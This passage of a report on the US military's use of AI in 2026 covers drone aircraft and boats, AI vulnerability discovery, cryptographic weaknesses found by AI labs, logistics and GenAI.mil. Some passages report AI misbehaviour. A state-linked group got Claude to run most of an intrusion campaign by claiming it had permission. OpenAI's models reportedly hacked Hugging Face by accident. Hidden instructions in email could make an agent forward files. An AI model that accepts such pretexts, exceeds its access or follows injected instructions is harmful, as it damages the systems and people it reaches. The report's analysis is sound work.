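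The same month, an Air Force unit ran daily YFQ-44A sorties without engineers or test pilots at the controls, according to The Aviationist's *YFQ-44 CCA Begins Testing with U.S. Air Force Experimental Operations Unit* (2026). In July a YFQ-44A fired a real missile at a "digital target", which existed only as data, so the test could not show whether the missile would hit an aircraft trying to escape. The U.S. Air Force's *Air Force conducts live-fire test for Collaborative Combat Aircraft program* states that a human operator makes every decision to release a weapon. In October an F-22 directed a YFQ-44A in flight, according to Singsit's *F-22 directs YFQ-44A drone in airborne autonomy test* (2026).

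By 3 December 2026, two aircraft of each type had flown from Nevada to Florida for Emerald Flag, their first large exercise with crewed fighters (Trevithick and Altman, 2026, *USAF ‘Fighter Drones’ Fly Cross-Country To Their First Large Scale Exercise*). An Air Force general has warned that pilots risk being overwhelmed by data, and the exercise should give the first good evidence on whether a pilot can manage CCAs while fighting.

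Plans have grown faster than budgets. The Air Force first planned for 100 collaborative combat aircraft (CCAs) by 2029, then more than 150 by the end of the decade. In September it raised the goal to at least 500 by 2032 (Trevithick, 2026, *Fleet Of At Least 500 Collaborative Combat Aircraft By 2032*), and it eventually wants about 1,000. At $30 million each, 500 aircraft would cost $15 billion. Army Recognition puts CCA funding at $891 million for fiscal 2026 and the request for 2027 at $1.43 billion. (The headline of Shephard Media's *Industry makes strides on CCA programme* gives a figure of nearly $1 billion, which may cover only part of the funding.) Even if the Air Force spent all of the 2027 request on aircraft, it could buy fewer than 50, and much of the money must pay for development. Production capacity looks like less of a limit, since Aerospace America reports a new production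 line that can build 150 a year.

### Uncrewed vessels

Ukraine has used uncrewed boats loaded with explosives to drive much of Russia's Black Sea Fleet away from Crimea, and the US Navy wants similar boats as well as larger vessels that could carry sensors or missiles. The DoD asked for about $1.7 billion for uncrewed surface vessels in fiscal 2026. The Pentagon has put its other drone programs under one new office, but the Navy has kept control of its medium uncrewed surface vessel (MUSV), according to The Maritime Executive's *Pentagon Puts All Drone Programs Under One Office, Except Navy's MUSV*.

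Drone boat trials off California in 2025 went badly. Reuters reported that one boat stalled and another hit it and ran over its deck. In a separate incident, a drone boat under tow suddenly accelerated and capsized the support boat, throwing its captain into the water. According to the Wall Street Journal, more than a dozen boats running Anduril's software rejected their commands and stopped during another exercise. Stopping was a safety feature, but in a battle it would make the boats stationary targets. The boats and their control software often came from different companies, and much of the trouble arose in getting the two to work together.

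### Is mass worth it?

The official case for large numbers of drones is based on how many rivals can build. In a statement reprinted as Seapower's *Department of War Establishes Direct Reporting Portfolio Manager for Unmanned Systems* (2026), the Pentagon's spokesman said that adversaries together make millions of uncrewed systems a year. A better argument is that cheap drones force a defender to use expensive interceptors, and a commander can lose a drone without losing a crew.

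Distance weakens this argument in the Pacific. Most of Ukraine's small drones fly a few tens of kilometres, but the Taiwan Strait is at least 130 kilometres wide and Guam is more than 2,500 kilometres from Taiwan. A ship, an aircraft or troops already on Taiwan would have to bring a $5,000 drone within range, and none of these is cheap or expendable. Larger drones such as LUCAS can cover more of the distance. The Pentagon would therefore do better to plan its own mixture of drones than to copy Ukraine's. Production is also a problem, because many small motors and magnets come from China.

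More drones also make it harder to tell friend from foe. Crewed aircraft carry equipment that answers a coded radio query, yet Kuwaiti forces shot down three American F-15E fighters by mistake in the first days of the Iran war. (All six crew members survived.) In February 2026 the US military used a laser against a drone over Texas that turned out to belong to US Customs and Border Protection, according to members of Congress. If defenders correctly identified 99% of 1,000 friendly drones, they would still fire at ten of them. Equipping drones to send coded replies would prevent many such mistakes, but it adds cost, and a drone keeping radio silence to hide from the enemy cannot reply.

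## Cyber defence, cyber attack and code-breaking

The security of the coded reply that marks a drone as friendly depends on the software that sends it and the mathematics that protects it, and AI can now find weaknesses in both. During 2026 frontier models found flaws in a very wide range of programs, and in December the NSA announced that AI companies had discovered weaknesses in some of the encryption in use. Defenders can also use AI to find weaknesses, but this helps only if they make repairs before somebody else finds the same flaws.

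### The defender's cycle

A software flaw is a mistake that lets someone make a program do things its owner did not intend, such as opening a file without a password. Defenders look for flaws, decide which to fix first and patch them. They also watch for intruders and respond to any they find. They have to keep repeating this work because every new version of a program brings new mistakes.

People used to find flaws by reading code, helped by programs called fuzzers that feed software random input until it crashes. A language model can read the code, guess where a check is missing, write a test and run it. The test is important because models sometimes report flaws that don't exist, and a test that triggers the flaw shows that it is real.

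A large network has more known flaws than its staff can fix in a week, so the staff have to rank them. A sensible rule is to multiply the chance that someone will use a flaw by the damage this would do. A flaw with a 1% chance of causing a $10 million loss has an expected loss of $100,000, so it should be fixed before one with a 20% chance of causing a $50,000 loss, where the expected loss is $10,000. AI can improve these estimates by checking whether outsiders can reach the faulty program, as long as the network's records are up to date.

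To patch a flaw, a model drafts a change to the code and runs the program's tests on it. A patch can pass every test and still break something the tests don't cover, so the program's maintainers should read it. Every owner of an affected system then has to install the patch, which may mean taking a hospital scanner or a ship's control system out of service.

Software spots intruders by learning what normal logins and traffic look like and flagging anything unusual. Because intrusions are rare, false alarms can outnumber real ones, as they can when software searches satellite pictures for launchers. If a network records 10 million events a day and the software wrongly flags one in 10,000, staff get 1,000 false alarms a day. AI agents can look into each alarm by pulling up related records, which is one reason Army Cyber Command wants a team of them.

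Responding to an attack means cutting off infected computers, changing passwords and restoring lost data. Software can isolate a computer within seconds, but wrongly isolating a headquarters in wartime would have the same effect as a successful enemy attack. It makes sense to let the software cut off a laptop automatically but require a person's approval for a command post.

Attackers mainly need the first of these skills. A test that shows a defender that a flaw is real also gives an attacker much of what an attack requires. A company selling a model that is excellent at finding flaws therefore can't easily limit its use to repair, except by choosing its customers.

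### DARPA's AI Cyber Challenge

The best public measurements of how well AI finds and patches software flaws come from a contest that DARPA ran from 2023 to August 2025. Teams built systems that combined language models with older tools and had to work without human help. *SoK* (2026), which studied the finalists' code and records, calls the contest the largest of its kind to date.

Forty-two teams entered the semifinals and seven reached the final, where DARPA gave them 54 million lines of code and four hours of cloud computing time each, according to Cybersecurity Dive. The code came from real open-source programs, in which the organisers had planted 70 flaws. Because they had planted the flaws, they could count the ones the systems missed.

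The finalists together found 54 of the 70 planted flaws (77%) and patched 43 (61%). DARPA also gives higher figures of 86% and 68%, which match the count in ARPA-H's *Challenge showcases AI’s power to secure America’s health care*, where the same 54 and 43 are out of 63 "challenges" instead of 70 flaws. By that measure, the teams had found 37% and patched 25% in the semifinals a year earlier.

The systems also found 18 flaws that no one had planted, 12 in Java programs and six in C programs. They wrote patches for 11, all of them in Java programs, according to DARPA's *AIxCC Main Stage Presentation*. The lack of patches for C programs matters because most operating systems and a lot of old military software are written in C or closely related languages.

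DARPA's staff were especially pleased with the price, about $152 per successful task. A "success" could be a proof that a flaw exists, a patch or a correct assessment of a report, and several teams could succeed on the same flaw. The teams spent $359,000 in all, or about $5,000 for each of the 72 different flaws they found. That is still cheap, as companies pay outside researchers from hundreds to hundreds of thousands of dollars for reporting one flaw.

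DARPA offered the finalists another $1.4 million to work on important open-source software, and by March 2026 they had found 83 more flaws in over 30 projects, Cybersecurity Dive reported. This work was a useful check because planted flaws may be easier to find than those that have survived years of expert reading.

These results are now well over a year old, and models have improved a lot since. In 2025, teams of specialists built elaborate systems around the language models of the time. In 2026, Anthropic reported that a single general-purpose model, Claude Mythos Preview, could find flaws and write working attacks on its own across a very wide range of software. OpenAI announced in September that its Astra model had reached a "critical" cybersecurity threshold, and at first gave only trusted testers access to the model's strongest cyber abilities, according to Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious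 as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026). "Critical" is the highest level in OpenAI's risk framework, and the 2025 version defined it roughly as the ability to attack many well-defended systems through unknown flaws without human help.

The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported that in July 2026 OpenAI's models inadvertently hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and that OpenAI later admitted it could have reacted sooner.

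### The NSA, Cyber Command and Mythos

The NSA's interception and protection work overlaps with the work of Cyber Command, which is also based at Fort Meade in Maryland. Cyber Command defends the DoD's own networks and can disable an enemy's servers. The two have traditionally shared a chief. They often need the same security flaw for different purposes. An NSA operator wants to stay unnoticed in a foreign network for years, while Cyber Command may want to shut the network down immediately, which would reveal the break-in.

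Cyber Command's known AI work is modest. It set up an AI task force in 2024, and DefenseScoop reported the following year that the command's 2026 budget request included $5 million for a new AI project. Classified spending may be much larger.

More has leaked about the NSA because its access to Anthropic's models became entangled in the DoD's dispute with the company. The DoD had designated Anthropic a supply chain risk, and the company lost its legal fight against the designation in September (Croxton, 2026, *Anthropic loses legal fight to shed DOD's designation as a 'supply-chain risk'*). Yet in the meantime the NSA, which is part of the DoD, was reportedly using Mythos for "offensive cyber operations". The claim comes from an early June Financial Times report, which cited two people and said six Anthropic employees were inside the agency, according to a Taiwanese summary by TechNews, *英媒：Anthropic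 告五角大廈卻替美國安局部署網攻 AI* (2026).

That same week Emil Michael, the DoD's chief technology officer, named Mythos as an example of the "cyber weapons" that companies were releasing and told them to be careful (Stassis, 2026, *AI companies have a responsibility to safeguard models against exploitation*). If the Financial Times was right, another part of the department was using Mythos as a weapon at the time.

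Kelley and DiMolfetta (2026) reported on 10 June, in *Feds want Mythos—and clear usage guidance from the White House*, that other agencies also wanted the model but were waiting for the White House to tell them whether and how they could use it. Two weeks later, parts of the NSA lost access to the newer Mythos 5 after the White House imposed limits, according to DiMolfetta (2026) in *Parts of NSA lose Mythos 5 access after White House imposes limits*. As of early December, it is unclear whether they have regained access, and no comparable account of Cyber Command's access appears to be public. Events that month showed that the NSA and Anthropic are still talking.

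### State-linked hackers

Most of the public evidence that government hackers use AI comes from the companies whose models they use. In February 2024 Microsoft and OpenAI named five groups linked to China, Russia, Iran and North Korea that had used OpenAI's models for small jobs such as translation, research and debugging code.

By late 2025 hackers were using AI for larger jobs. That November, Anthropic reported that a group it believed to be sponsored by the Chinese state had used its AI model Claude to try to break into about 30 organisations, including technology companies and government agencies. Anthropic estimated that Claude did 80–90% of the work and that people stepped in only for a few decisions. The hackers had told Claude that they were testing security with permission. They got into only a small number of their targets, and Claude sometimes reported passwords that didn't work.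 Some security researchers complained that Anthropic had published too little technical detail for others to check its account.

Such reports probably understate the problem, since a company can see misuse only of its own service. Hackers who run an openly available model on their own computers leave no record with a vendor. Government warnings don't supply the missing evidence. In October 2026 the NSA joined the FBI in an advisory on Chinese government-linked hackers who combine "automated and hands-on" methods, but "automated" could describe ordinary scripts, so the advisory doesn't show that the hackers used AI.

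### Encryption and the discoveries of December 2026

Public-key cryptography lets two computers that have never been in contact agree on a secret key over an open line. It relies on calculations that are easy to do and very hard to reverse. In RSA, one of the most common systems, a computer can multiply two huge prime numbers in an instant, but recovering them from the product would take far longer than anyone can wait. Elliptic-curve systems use a similar one-way problem about points on a curve. A large enough quantum computer could solve both problems, though nobody has built one yet. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has therefore issued "post-quantum" standards since 2024, based on other problems that should be hard for quantum computers too.

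Three sets of AI findings appeared within half a year, and people easily confused them:

| Finding | What it affects | Details | Danger as of early December |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, July 2026 | HAWK, a proposed signature scheme, and a shortened version of the AES cipher | Published | None to systems in use |
| Anthropic, 30 November 2026 | ML-KEM and ML-DSA, two of the post-quantum standards | Published | Theoretical |
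| Anthropic and OpenAI, disclosed in December 2026 | Some encryption now in use | Withheld | Not "immediate and widespread", by the US government's assessment |

Independent cryptographers concluded that the November attack would need far more computing power than existing attacks, which are already impractical, according to *NSA calls for immediate encryption upgrade after private warnings* (Sabin, 2026).

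On 2 December the NSA told owners of national security systems, which include classified and military networks, to "immediately accelerate" their move to post-quantum cryptography. It wrote that AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting "some cryptographic systems currently in use" but did not identify them. It said owners should list every place where they use vulnerable encryption, give priority to chips and firmware that may be impossible to update later, and build in "cryptographic agility", the ability to swap one algorithm for another. New national security purchases must use quantum-resistant algorithms from 1 January 2027, and an executive order in June had moved the deadline for the whole federal government from 2035 to 2030, according to *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption* (Otto, 2026).

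Early coverage tied this warning to the November papers, but Ollie Whitehouse, the technology chief of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), corrected that the next day. *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat, separate from Anthropic research* (Martin, 2026) reported his confirmation that the discovery was separate, new and valid, and that it concerned algorithms in use. The NCSC had learned of it from its American partner through classified channels. The finding is probably real, because a second government's experts vouched for it, although they may have relied on the same American material.

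On 5 December, Anthropic (2026) published a joint statement with OpenAI saying that researchers at the two companies had separately found weaknesses "in the underlying mathematics" while testing unreleased models. The weaknesses do not affect the post-quantum standards. The companies named no algorithms and withheld their methods and the exact dates of discovery. They promised to finish moving their own systems to post-quantum cryptography in the first half of 2027, several years earlier than planned, which suggests they take the danger seriously.

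The silence led to many guesses, which *Silence at NIST, Panic on X* (Soghoian, 2026) collects. Matthew Prince, the head of the internet company Cloudflare, advised people to assume that both RSA and elliptic curves were affected. Filippo Valsorda, who maintains a widely used cryptography library, inferred from the NSA's guidance that the discovery may be a way to attack 256-bit elliptic curves with ordinary computers. The security expert Bruce Schneier heard from a source that one such curve, P-256, was "broken". According to the news site Bloomingbit, the Financial Times reported that the research does not break RSA-2048, a common form of RSA. Elliptic curves are therefore a better guess than RSA, though still only a guess.

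Cryptographers can correctly call a code broken even when the attack on it is still too slow to use. The best published attack on a 256-bit curve needs about 2¹²⁸ steps, which would take over ten trillion years on a machine that did a billion billion steps a second. A new attack that needed only 2¹⁰⁰ steps would break the curve in the cryptographer's sense, because it would be 268 million times faster, but the same machine would still need about 40,000 years. An attack that needed 2⁸⁰ steps would take two weeks. A government could then read its most important targets' messages, but criminals still couldn't afford to. Whitehouse's remark that the threat would remain "the domain of national security" would fit an attack that only governments could afford, or one that may soon reach that point. Johnson (2026), in *OpenAI, Anthropic say their nonpublic cryptography research presents no ‘immediate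 threat’*, notes that neither the companies nor the government have revealed whether the discovery merely weakens the mathematics or defeats it completely.

### What a spy agency could do with a broken cipher

An intelligence service can store encrypted messages until it can decrypt them. The NSA warned that adversaries are already doing this to American traffic, and the NSA presumably does the same to theirs. Changing the encryption algorithm protects only messages sent after the change.

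The cryptographer Michele Mosca expressed the resulting deadline as an inequality. If data must stay secret for *x* years and the switch to new encryption takes *y* years, the data is at risk when an attack arrives in fewer than *x* + *y* years. An informant's name, for example, may need protecting for 40 years. If the switch takes four years, an attack 43 years from now would still come too soon. An attacker could also forge digital signatures, so that a malicious update appears to come from the real manufacturer.

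So the agency that issued the 2 December warning also had a professional interest in the weakness. Soghoian asks whether the NSA already knew of it and kept quiet. The question is fair, because the agency employs many mathematicians and has known more than academics before. But nobody has published evidence that it knew of this weakness and kept quiet, and only people with access to classified information can say whether it did.

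### Disclose a flaw or keep it

The US government uses the Vulnerabilities Equities Process to decide whether to disclose a security flaw or keep it secret. Several agencies weigh the flaw's intelligence value against the harm it could do to Americans if someone else used it. Soghoian argues that the process is tilted towards secrecy and probably doesn't cover attacks on the mathematics of encryption. The public can't check the balance very well, because the government's first published count, which the journalist Kim Zetter reported in 2025, showed that it disclosed 39 flaws in fiscal 2023 but not how many it kept.

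There is a strong case for keeping some software flaws secret when they give access that no other source could, for example to a hostile state's missile programme. But the secret can leak. The NSA used one flaw in Windows for more than five years before a group calling itself the Shadow Brokers published the agency's attack tool in April 2017. A month later, the WannaCry attack used the tool and disrupted British hospitals. Microsoft had issued a patch in March, but many computer owners had not installed it.

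AI weakens the case for keeping flaws secret because it raises the chance that rivals will find them too. In 2017 Lillian Ablon and Andy Bogart of the RAND Corporation studied a collection of secret flaws and estimated that outsiders discovered about 5.7% of them each year. At that rate, outsiders have a 25% chance of finding a given flaw within five years. If AI raised the rate to a hypothetical 50% a year, the chance would be 75% within two years. The joint statement provides a hint of such a rise, since two companies found weaknesses within months of each other, but they haven't revealed whether the weaknesses were the same.

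In December the government took a middle course, telling everyone to replace their cryptography without explaining what was wrong with it. This lets defenders start work without showing attackers how to exploit the flaw. But it also leaves engineers unsure what to replace first, and a rushed migration can itself bring down important systems. The secrecy may also preserve some opportunities for espionage, because a foreign ministry that is slow to switch remains vulnerable, though no evidence shows that this was the government's motive.

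### Who gains more, attackers or defenders?

Official warnings are mostly about future attacks. In June the Five Eyes, the intelligence alliance of the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, warned that the timeline for AI-enabled attacks "is not years, it is months", according to NTD's *AI-Powered Cyberattacks on Advanced Systems May Be Months Away, Intel Agencies Warn*. In August more than 100 companies gave a similar warning in an open letter, which Axios covered in *OpenAI, Anthropic issue dire cyber threat warning* (2026). Many of the signatories profit from alarm because they sell AI or security products, though they may still be right.

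Defenders have to close every way into a system because an attacker needs only one. They must also test each patch, whereas attackers don't care if their AI crashes a stranger's server. But a software company can search its own source code for flaws before it sells a program, with as much computing power as it likes, and one repair then protects every customer who installs it. The signatories of the August letter agree that AI is already giving defenders new ways to fix weaknesses.

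In cryptography, the timing may favour defenders. The cryptographer Matthew Green, quoted in Willison (2026), argued in July that AI has become good at code-breaking just as the world is choosing new algorithms, so it can expose the bad ones before everyone depends on them. He said this would not hold if AI undermined all the hard problems that encryption needs. November's result falls far short of that, but it left Anthropic "somewhat less confident" in the mathematics of two new standards over the long run. Cryptographic agility, the ability to switch algorithms easily, therefore looks safer than relying on any one replacement.

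For ordinary software, the outcome depends mostly on how quickly owners install patches. Suppose a network's owners learn of ten serious flaws a month and take two months to patch each one. They have about 20 known flaws open at any time. If AI raises the number to 100 a month and they work no faster, they have 200 open. To get back to 20, they would have to install each patch within six days. Writing the patch is no longer the slow part, since the systems in DARPA's contest took 45 minutes on average to produce one.

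A browser that updates itself overnight can meet that pace, and its users will probably be safer than before, but a water plant or a warship at sea often can't. The DoD owns a great deal of equipment that is hard to update. The GAO reported in 2018 that testers had found serious flaws in nearly every weapon system under development that they examined, and the military keeps many of its weapons for 30 years or more. For at least the next few years, AI seems likely to help attackers most against old systems that are hard to update, including some that the military most needs.

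## Logistics, maintenance and office work

Weapons with long service lives are expensive to maintain as well as hard to patch. The DoD spends nearly $90 billion a year on maintaining weapons, according to GAO's *Military Readiness* (2022). AI can help by predicting which parts will fail and which supplies units will need, and language models now help with paperwork across the department. The services have some good examples of savings from predictive maintenance but few measurements. For office work, the DoD has published counts of users but almost nothing about the time they save.

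### When to replace a part that still works

Mechanics can wait for a part to break, replace it on a fixed schedule, or try to predict the failure. Waiting is often the most expensive choice, because a broken part may damage others or strand an aircraft far from its base. A fixed schedule means discarding parts that would have lasted much longer and missing those that wear out early.

To predict a failure, a model compares an aircraft's latest sensor readings, such as temperature and vibration, with readings taken before past failures recorded in repair logs. It then estimates the chance that a part will fail within a set period.

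A simple rule is to replace a part early if *p* × *F* > *R*, where *p* is the estimated chance of failure within the period, *F* is the cost of a failure and *R* is the cost of early replacement. Suppose a gearbox has a 10% chance of failing next month, a failure would cost $200,000 and early replacement costs $15,000. The expected cost of waiting is $20,000, so early replacement is cheaper. If the chance of failure were below 7.5%, waiting would be cheaper.

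If 100 aircraft have such a gearbox, replacing all the gearboxes costs $1.5 million, while waiting would lead to about ten failures and cost $2 million. The rule saves $500,000, but 90 of the 100 gearboxes would have lasted the month, so mechanics who judge the software by the parts they remove will think it is usually wrong. The supply system also has to find 100 new gearboxes at once instead of ten.

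The rule also depends on accurate probabilities. If only 5% of the gearboxes given a 10% chance of failure would fail, waiting costs $10,000 on average and each early replacement wastes $5,000. The probabilities are harder to check once crews follow the software's advice, because a part they have removed can no longer fail in service, so somebody has to inspect the removed parts for wear.

Predictions can be very good when the data are clean. Ürgen and Altınel (2026), in *Predictive Maintenance*, used readings from 21 sensors on jet engines simulated by NASA to estimate how many flights each engine had left. The estimates were typically off by about 13 flights for engines run under constant conditions, and 16 for engines with varied flying and two kinds of fault. Their model separated engines within 30 flights of failure from healthier ones almost perfectly. Failures are harder to predict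 in real fleets, because repair logs have gaps and mechanics replace many parts before they break, which leaves few failures to learn from.

### Twenty years of pilot projects

The DoD first told the services to adopt predictive maintenance in 2002. By June 2022 they all had trials, mostly on aircraft, but GAO found that none of them regularly replaced parts because a model had forecast a failure. The services did report some impressive results:

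- The Army credited predictive maintenance with helping it avoid four serious aircraft accidents. It also estimated that it had avoided $215 million in costs on Black Hawk helicopters over six years.
- The Navy reported about 80% fewer cases in which low oxygen or cabin pressure impaired pilots of F/A-18s and related jets, after it introduced a monitoring tool in 2019.
- The Marine Corps reported that its amphibious assault vehicles spent 32% less time out of service.

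These are the services' own figures, and an "avoided" cost is an estimate of what a failure would have cost. Army officials told GAO that they didn't have enough data to show that predictive maintenance had improved readiness. The Navy's drop is large enough to take seriously, though the figure doesn't separate the tool's effect from that of any other changes.

GAO also found the two problems one would expect from the gearbox example. The Air Force had no additional spare parts for predictive maintenance on its KC-135 tankers, and mechanics in all four services doubted the predictions. In the first trial aboard a destroyer, the USS Mason, the crew did not act on the software's prompts, partly because some of the algorithms were wrong. In a second trial, with corrected algorithms and some coaching, the crew acted on more of the prompts.

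By January 2026 the services had carried out nine of GAO's 16 recommendations, according to GAO's tracking. Each service had put one office in charge of predictive maintenance, and the Navy also had measurable goals and a procedure for monitoring results. The Army, Marine Corps and Air Force had neither, more than three years after GAO asked for them.

Progress since then looks slow. In the summer of 2026, Air Force officials said most of their AI maintenance work was still experimentation or market research (DefenseScoop, *Air Force explores AI tools to predict aircraft failures, strengthen sustainment*, 2026). The service already uses predictive software on the engines of the T-38 trainer and the C-130 transport. Colonel Timothy Spaulding, who runs its bomber programmes, plans to add AI to B-52 maintenance within a year, but said that turning decades of old records into reliable predictions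 is "very difficult to do in practice".

Better predictions will not solve the shortage of mechanics. *Pentagon Using AI to Address Weapon System Readiness Challenges* (Luckenbaugh, 2026) describes Monument, an AI tool that estimates how much readiness the DoD would gain by buying more of a particular part. Patrick Kelleher, the official in charge of materiel readiness, said that AI was helping with the parts problem, but that the department had too few repair workers to do the work already planned and that there was "no short-term fix".

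### Forecasting what units will order

The Defense Logistics Agency (DLA) supplies most of the items the forces use up, from uniforms and fuel to spare parts. Its forecasts are poor, and *Transforming defense logistics planning* (Bella, 2026), published on the agency's website, explains why. About 80% of its five million items average no orders in a year, and a part ordered once in five years gives a model very little to learn from. The agency's current methods use only each item's past figures. They produce adequate plans for 60% of items, too much stock for 20% and too little for the other 20%. Repeating past demand would be 50% accurate, three percentage points better than the agency's published forecast.

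Part of the trouble is that the agency can't see what units actually use. If the Army uses ten of a part every week but orders 130 each quarter, the agency sees four sudden jumps a year instead of steady demand, and it holds extra stock in case of another jump. It has tried sharing data with the Army and two uses of machine learning:

| Change | Reported gain | Limit |
|---|---|---|
| Army data on the use of parts for Bradley armoured vehicles | 8% better accuracy for fast-moving items | No gain for almost 80% of items |
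| Machine-learning forecasts of demand for 50,000 items | 3.5% better accuracy and $102 million less over-forecasting | Simulated results from a 2019 project, which the agency restarted in July 2025 |
| Machine-learning estimates of suppliers' delivery times | Expected to cut the error by 32 days | Planners did not accept every estimate |

The work on delivery times has changed practice the most, since planners used the model to revise 165,000 delivery times in March 2025. Suppliers take more than six months to deliver about 70% of the items the agency stocks. An engine alarm 30 flights before a failure comes much too late to order such a part, so predictive maintenance works best when the agency has already stocked the part based on a good demand forecast.

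### Getting supplies through under attack

Ordinary routing software looks for the fastest road, which is also the easiest for an enemy to predict. If two roads lead to a unit and the enemy can mine only one, a convoy that always takes the faster road will hit the mines every time once the enemy notices, while one that chooses by coin toss will hit them half the time. With many roads, some more exposed than others, a program has to calculate the best probability of choosing each route, assuming that the enemy also chooses well.

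*Contested Route Planning* (Černý, Iyengar and Kroer, 2025) describes a program for planning supply routes that may be attacked, developed in cooperation with the US Office of Naval Research and tested on real road maps. On a simulated supply run from Kramatorsk to Niu-York in eastern Ukraine, a truck on the fastest road had an 8% chance of getting through the heaviest attack. A fixed route that avoided the most exposed places raised this to 20%, and choosing randomly among good routes raised it to 71%. On a longer run across southern California, random choice raised the chance only from under 2% to 29%, because much of the traffic has to pass through the same few bottlenecks.

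The comparison between methods is more useful than the percentages, which depend on assumed odds of surviving each attack. The simulated enemy also has to choose where to strike without seeing which road the truck has taken. Drone crews in Ukraine commonly attack trucks by spotting and following them, which would defeat the method.

Predictability is also a problem when planners decide where to put forces and supplies before a war. Norris, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Posture and Sustainment Optimization Under Adversarial Uncertainty*, simulated 20 military assets spread over five bases in the Pacific region. Under a simple rule that fills the most valuable bases first, readiness fell by 57% when the enemy targeted those bases. A program that allowed for several possible patterns of attack did up to 20% better than this rule when some bases were clearly more threatened than others. The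 team describes the rule as current practice but did not test its program against human planners.

Planners have only begun to test tools of this kind. In January 2026 the Defense Innovation Unit paid for two prototypes of the Joint Sustainment Decision Tool, according to Federal News Network's *DoD building AI tools to predict, mitigate risks to sustainment supply chain* (2026). The tool gathers supply data from across the services, flags likely shortages and suggests ways round them. Pacific Command, Northern Command, the DLA and the Army's command for Europe and Africa will test it until at least March 2027. Lieutenant Colonel James Toomey of Northern Command said that if a port or rail line closed, the AI could recommend alternatives in seconds, while a group with a spreadsheet would need days or weeks. This is one user's estimate of speed and doesn't measure the quality of the recommendations.

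AI logistics tools can't give good results if the stock records are wrong, and an enemy who breaks into a supply database could falsify them. Brent Ingraham, who heads acquisition and logistics for the Army, said in June that the service still has to work out how to make sure commanders can trust the data, according to DefenseScoop's *Pentagon looks to AI, other tech to help tackle contested logistics challenges* (2026).

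### GenAI.mil

GenAI.mil is the AI tool that most DoD employees are likely to encounter. The portal opened in December 2025 with only Google's Gemini and added ChatGPT and Grok on 31 August 2026 (Vincent, *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon’s enterprise genAI portal*, 2026). Staff may use all three models with sensitive information, but not classified information. Anthropic's Claude is not available on the portal because of the dispute over permitted uses.

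Users can chat with a model, upload files for it to use in its answers, and have it search the web or research a question at length, according to CDO Magazine's *Pentagon Expands GenAI.mil as AI Adoption Accelerates Across Military Operations* (2026). Most known uses involve documents, such as contracts, travel forms, job descriptions and reports to Congress. The CDAO also planned to move its tool for searching defence policy documents into the portal in June.

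One official with access to the portal complained to Vincent in September that it had no API access, so other software, such as a supply database, couldn't send requests to the models. The official also couldn't build agents or use the models inside an email inbox. Vincent's *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (2026) quotes the official as saying that they pay for Claude at home and do in 20 minutes what takes four hours on government systems.

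The complaint about agents is puzzling, because GenAI.mil has had a tool for building them, Agent Designer, since March 2026. Claw Times, a minor news site, reported that staff built about 100,000 agents with it in five weeks, and in July the CDAO was teaching sailors in Hawaii to build them. The official may not have had access to the tool, or may have meant agents that can act in other systems. Without an API or a link to email, an assistant can draft a reply, but somebody has to copy it into a message and send it. Hegseth's Enterprise Agents project should close this gap, but no results are public as of early December.

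### Users and hours saved

GenAI.mil gained users very fast. Emil Michael, the DoD's technology chief, said that the department had 80,000 AI users in December 2025, compared with 1.5 million on the portal by June (DefenseScoop, 2026). The portal's total reached almost 1.7 million by 2 July (Kelley, 2026). Fortune (2026) still reported 1.7 million on 1 September, so growth had probably slowed once more than half of the department's three million people had tried it.

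These totals don't show how often people use GenAI.mil. TechRadar's *‘Use GenAI.mil, do the best you can'* and The Next Web's *The Pentagon’s AI platform went from 80,000 users to 1.5 million* both reported 1.5 million daily users, which is almost certainly a mistake. By late May, 1.3 million users had sent 57 million prompts, according to CDO Magazine. That is about 44 each in more than five months, or roughly two a week for someone who joined at the start. Even at one prompt a day, 1.5 million people would have sent 57 million in 38 days.

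Some use is also compulsory. One official told Vincent that staff may not bring in work unless they have run it through AI at least once. This rule raises the number of users whether or not the AI helps them, though it may be a reasonable way to make people learn to use AI.

Michael said that a report to Congress that would take 200 hours of staff time could take five with GenAI.mil. TechRadar quotes this as an example, and no test supports it. The DoD sent Congress about 1,400 reports in 2020. If AI saved 195 hours on each, it would save 273,000 hours a year, the work of about 150 people. That is a tiny share of a workforce of three million, so any large gain has to come from everyday tasks, for which nobody has published timings.

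In the wider economy, analysts cited by Fortune (2026) in June found that AI saves workers up to an hour a day but raises productivity only modestly or not at all. People may spend the hour checking the AI's work, or writing more documents that colleagues then have to read. When the DoD links the models to email, it could test whether they raise productivity by giving the link to a random half of offices first and comparing how long both groups take over the same tasks and how many mistakes they make. It does not appear to have published any such comparison.

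### Errors and leaks

The harm done by a language model's fluent mistakes depends on who reads them. A contracting officer who knows the rules will probably catch a false statement in a draft. Michael argued that reports to Congress suit AI partly because only a handful of people read them, but a mistake in one could easily go unnoticed for the same reason, and Congress uses these reports to oversee the department. The Air Force also uses AI to check documents when it evaluates whether the KC-46 tanker is safe to fly. The software flags anything abnormal for engineers, and an abnormality it misses could matter far more than a mistake in a draft or report.

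Data can leak when somebody pastes classified material into GenAI.mil, which is not approved to hold it. Connecting the models to email would add another risk, because an outsider could send a message containing hidden instructions, and an agent that reads the inbox might follow them and forward files. Officials want such features, but the added risk of attack is a good reason to introduce them slowly.

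### Using AI to decide what is secret

On 5 October 2026 Deputy Defense Secretary Steve Feinberg ordered a pilot in which AI will help manage classified information, according to DefenseScoop's *Pentagon launches pilot program that will use AI to manage sensitive information* (2026). The DoD has six months to start using the Automated Classification Management Environment, a set of AI tools from the Air Force, on a small scale. If the pilot succeeds, the system will become the single reference for all the department's original classification decisions, which are the first rulings that a kind of information, such as the range of a missile, is secret. Staff then apply each ruling to every document that mentions the subject, so one wrong entry can affect thousands of documents.

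There is a strong case for automating classification decisions. Hundreds of officials make them with outdated software and often classify too much, which keeps useful information from allies and other parts of the DoD. The department also has a backlog of about 140 million paper pages. At one minute a page, reading them would take about 1,300 people a full year.

With so many pages, even a low error rate would do harm. If 5% of the pages contain real secrets and the software wrongly clears 1% of those, it would release 70,000 secret pages. Officials can later release a page that the software wrongly held back, but they can't recover one that a rival has copied. The software should therefore clear a page only when it is extremely unlikely to contain a secret, and people should check a random sample of the cleared pages.

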